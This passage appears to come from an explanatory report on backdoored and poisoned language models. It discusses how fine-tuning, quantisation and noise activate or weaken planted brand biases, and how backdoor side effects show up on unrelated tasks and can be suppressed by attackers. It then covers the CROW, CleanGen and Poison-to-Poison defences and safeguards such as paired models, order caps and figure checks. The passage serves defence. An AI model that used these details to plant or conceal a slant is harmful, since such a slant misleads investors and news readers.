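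Some of the buyer's choices weakened the attack considerably, although Gloaguen and colleagues describe it as robust to them. With a LoRA adapter instead of full fine-tuning, the rate on Llama fell from 43.6% to 8.8% for medical questions, from 26.1% to 3.6% for mathematics and from 12.7% to 0.2% for programming. A much higher or lower learning rate also reduced it sharply. Training for longer weakened the attack less reliably. After five times as many steps, the rate had dropped to 8.2% on mathematics but was still 31.1% on medical questions and 10.9% on programming.

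The preparation lowered the models' scores on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 59.0 to 51.6 for the Llama model and from 76.3 to 66.5 for Phi-2. A buyer might not notice the drop, particularly if the model was better at the job she wanted it for. Gloaguen and colleagues prepared another model that scored 48% on a Galician-language benchmark, compared with 42% for the version without their changes. After fine-tuning, this model mentioned McDonald's in up to 92.3% of answers. A steel-sector model with a good benchmark score could also have a dormant bias towards Corvell.

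*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this attack requires a lot of computing power and that nobody has shown it on models above 3 billion parameters. It also describes a related attack in which quantisation (storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory) activates the planted behaviour.

Quantisation can also help the buyer. Storing the Llama model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 raised its brand mentions from 0.3% to 91.8%, though 8 bits had no visible effect. Adding enough random noise to the weights raised brand mentions to 99.1%. A buyer could therefore damage a copy of a checkpoint in either way and test it before paying for fine-tuning. For a backdoor tied to Corvell, the test would still need to include Corvell's name, so it makes sense to run the entity-swap test on both the damaged copy and the fine-tuned model.

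### Odd behaviour on unrelated tasks

An attacker who poisons a general-purpose checkpoint doesn't know what its users will train it to do. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Ripple Effect* that a backdoor meant for one task can produce absurd results on another, side effects they call backdoor complications.

Researchers poisoned BERT and three other general models so that they gave any film review starting with the word "Trump" a preset sentiment label. They then adapted the models to other tasks, including sorting encyclopaedia entries into 14 categories, such as companies, athletes and animals. When the preset label had been "negative", the adapted BERT model put 99.88% of entries with the trigger word in the category "animal", compared with 6.09% of entries without it. On a test of grammar, a "negative" backdoor caused most sentences with the trigger to be labelled "unacceptable",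 while a "positive" one caused most to be labelled "acceptable".

A likely explanation is that the backdoor gives every triggered text nearly the same internal representation. If h(x*) ≈ v for every triggered text x*, a new output layer with weights W computes

$$W h(x^*) \approx W v$$

The result is the same each time, so the model always chooses the same category. That category is largely an accident of the new training.

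The fund could use this as an extra test that takes little effort. It could train the downloaded checkpoint to sort headlines by topic, put each company's name into the same few hundred headlines, and compare the results. If the model labelled nearly every Corvell headline "sport", the fund would have good reason to reject the checkpoint, even if it only wanted a sentiment model.

These experiments are weaker evidence that backdoors survive fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues trained only the new output layer of each model, so the weights that held the backdoor never changed. Training the whole model might have weakened the backdoor and reduced its side effects.

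An attacker can also suppress the side effects by adding other tasks to the poisoned training and teaching the model to ignore the trigger on them. *Backdoor Complications* (2026) reports that this suppresses side effects on tasks the attacker did not train on, while the intended attack still succeeds almost every time. Strange topic labels are therefore a useful warning, but a checkpoint that produces normal labels may still contain a backdoor.

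### CROW and CleanGen

Fine-tuning for a job removes a backdoor only by accident. CROW and CleanGen are meant to do it deliberately, without anyone knowing the trigger.

CROW relies on how a model's internal activity changes from layer to layer. Its developers observed that this activity changes fairly smoothly on clean inputs but jumps about on triggered ones. A simple measure of the change between layer l and the next is

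$$1 - \cos(h_l, h_{l+1})$$

where h_l is the vector of activity at layer l. The measure is zero when the two vectors point the same way. CROW fine-tunes the suspect model to keep such changes small, in the hope that the trigger can no longer divert it.

CleanGen leaves the weights alone and checks the model's words as it writes them. A second model, assumed to be clean, reads the same text. For each token v that the suspect model proposes, the program compares the two probabilities:

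$$r = \frac{P_{\text{suspect}}(v)}{P_{\text{reference}}(v)}$$

If r is too high, the program replaces the token with the reference model's choice. Suppose the suspect model gives "swiftly" a probability of 60% in a summary of Corvell's recall, and the reference model gives it 2%. The ratio is 30, so with a cutoff of 20 the program would replace the word. A subtler slant might get through. If each word in a ten-word phrase were three times as likely under the suspect model, the whole phrase would be about 59,000 times as likely, but no single word would reach the cutoff.

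Das and colleagues tried both repairs on the Llama 2 models they had poisoned to slant answers about OpenAI, Joe Biden and abortion. The table shows results for the attacks meant to make answers more negative, with negativity scored from 0 to 1. The unpoisoned model scored 0.13 for negativity and 0.46 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Where the table gives a range, it covers the two versions of that attack.

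| Attack | Negativity without repair | After CROW | After CleanGen | MMLU after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two words together | 0.17–0.21 | 0.14–0.15 | 0.13–0.14 | 0.40 |
| EmbedX | 0.21–0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Virtual prompt injection | 0.37–0.48 | 0.39–0.44 | 0.13–0.14 | 0.33–0.40 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.12–0.13 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| DPO | 0.26–0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13–0.14 | 0.29 |

CROW worked well against the weaker attacks but had little effect on virtual prompt injection, the strongest one. It reduced that attack's average slant on abortion from 0.36 to 0.23, but answers about OpenAI, the only company among the topics, became slightly more negative after the repair. Perhaps a slanted answer about a company does not cause the sudden internal changes that CROW is designed to suppress.

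The repair also greatly reduced the model's general ability. Its MMLU score fell from 0.46 to 0.29. Each MMLU question has four options, so guessing scores about 0.25, and the fall erased about four-fifths of the model's advantage over guessing. Das and colleagues suggest that the poisoned training changed weights that were also useful for other things, so changing them again did wider damage.

When an attack was meant to plant praise, CROW sometimes left the model more critical than it had been before the poisoning. After the DPO attack, for example, the negativity score averaged 0.15 to 0.19, depending on the version. A fund that tried to repair a model biased towards Corvell could end up with one biased against Corvell. But the praise attacks had hardly worked, so these tests are weak evidence about whether either method can remove praise that was planted successfully.

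CleanGen returned negativity to roughly its normal level for every attack and hardly changed the models' general ability. One row of averages in the paper lists an MMLU score of about 0.24 for some of the repaired models, but the individual scores being averaged are all 0.44 or higher, so the row is probably a mistake. CleanGen has to keep both models in memory and run them together, which Das and colleagues say doubles the computational overhead.

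The test was close to ideal for CleanGen because the reference model was the original that Das and colleagues had trained further to make the poisoned ones, so they differed only in what that training had added. A firm that downloads a specialised model may know which general model it came from and be able to use that as the reference. But the general model would also give low probabilities to specialist terms and house style, so CleanGen might remove some of what the firm wanted from the specialised model. An unrelated reference model would have more harmless differences from the specialised model, which CleanGen could mistake for poison.

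### Overwriting a trigger with a harmless one

*P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers an earlier stage, when a firm has to train on data it doesn't trust. Its method, Poison-to-Poison, plants a second, harmless backdoor meant to override the attacker's.

The firm copies part of its training set, adds its own trigger to each copied headline, and gives the copies new labels. "Negative", "neutral" and "positive" might become "A", "B" and "C". It then trains the model on both the original headlines and the copies. When it uses the model, it adds the same trigger to every headline and reads only the new labels, so it no longer uses the word "positive", which the attacker has linked to Corvell's name.

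Zhao and colleagues tested Poison-to-Poison on two general models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, using film reviews and six kinds of attack. Most poison rates were 2%. The attacks succeeded almost every time without a defence and between 0.33% and 13.82% of the time with Poison-to-Poison. Some of the remaining successes may have been ordinary errors, since even an unpoisoned model mislabels a few reviews. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 96%. With ONION, a filter that deletes odd words, an inserted-sentence trigger still worked about 94% of the time.

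The copied headlines need to be trustworthy. If the investment firm copied a random quarter of its 50,000 headlines, it would copy about 62 of the 250 planted ones. Each would teach the model that Corvell's bad news is a "C", the new word for "positive", and the planted headlines would outnumber correctly labeled Corvell headlines by about the same ratio as in the full set. A firm that has several thousand headlines from a source it trusts should copy those instead.

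The added computation is modest compared with CleanGen's. The benign examples amounted to 20% to 30% of the training set, so the firm would train on 60,000 to 65,000 headlines instead of 50,000, and it would need only one model afterwards. For summaries, the method adds a harmless prefix to the desired answer instead of changing a label. It is less clear why this should remove a slant, because the model can write a flattering summary after a prefix as easily as without one.

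Poison-to-Poison also does not directly repair a finished checkpoint. The fund in the opening example could fine-tune the model it downloaded with new labels and its own trigger. This might well help, but the published tests cover poison in the fine-tuning data, not a backdoor already in the model.

### Limiting the damage

A firm may have to use a model without knowing whether a repair worked. Scanners cannot confirm that it did. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports that some techniques flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoors. For agents that run commands, Hu and colleagues recommend checking each command before it runs, restricting what the agent may do, and asking a person to confirm risky operations. These safeguards work regardless of the trigger. Financial and news models need equivalent safeguards for scores, trades and published text.

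One option is to run a second model from a different source alongside the first. Suppose the firm scores two Corvell headlines a day, half of them bad news, and sound models normally disagree on 10% of headlines. Over 30 days, the firm should see about six disagreements. If the first model calls all the bad news "positive", the firm will see about 30. It can then read those headlines and find out which model is wrong.

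The second model needs different fine-tuning data as well as a different checkpoint. If the firm trained both models on the same 50,000 headlines, both would learn to favour Corvell and their outputs would rarely differ. Two summarising models are harder to compare, because even clean models produce different summaries, but a reviewer could look for Corvell articles where only one of the two summaries mentions the recall.

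Limiting how far one score can move a decision would make the attack less profitable, though it would not reveal the backdoor. In Rizvani and colleagues' trading system, if news has half the weight, a backdoor that changes Corvell's average score from −1 to 1 moves the combined signal by 1. If the firm caps the news contribution at 0.2 in either direction, the backdoor can move the signal by at most 0.4. The cap also weakens the effect of genuine news.

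Limiting the size of orders is simpler. By the square-root rule, cutting the misled fund's $400,000 order to $100,000 halves the price rise, from 0.4% to 0.2%. The promoter's best profit falls further, because he can also sell fewer shares at the higher price:

$$\text{best profit} = \frac{1}{3}\,\sigma\,Q\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}} \propto Q^{3/2}$$

Cutting the order to a quarter of its size reduces the profit to an eighth, or about $67 instead of $530. The limit would have to cover all the firm's trades in Corvell over several days, since a backdoor can produce the same mistake every morning. It would not protect readers of a slanted summary.

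Before a story is published, a program can check every figure in it against the company's filing or the original article. If the model turns Corvell's $12 million loss into a $30 million profit, the program can block the story. It should also check the period and unit, because a correct figure from the wrong quarter can be just as misleading, and it should check quotations against the speech or transcript.

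This check would pass "Corvell acts swiftly", because it contains no figure, and would also pass a summary that omits the recall. The newsroom can catch some omissions with a program that lists the article's main figures, including the 4,000 recalled girders, and flags any summary that leaves them out for an editor to review. Good summaries also leave out figures, so there would be many false alarms, but the editor would begin to notice if a model regularly dropped bad news about one company.
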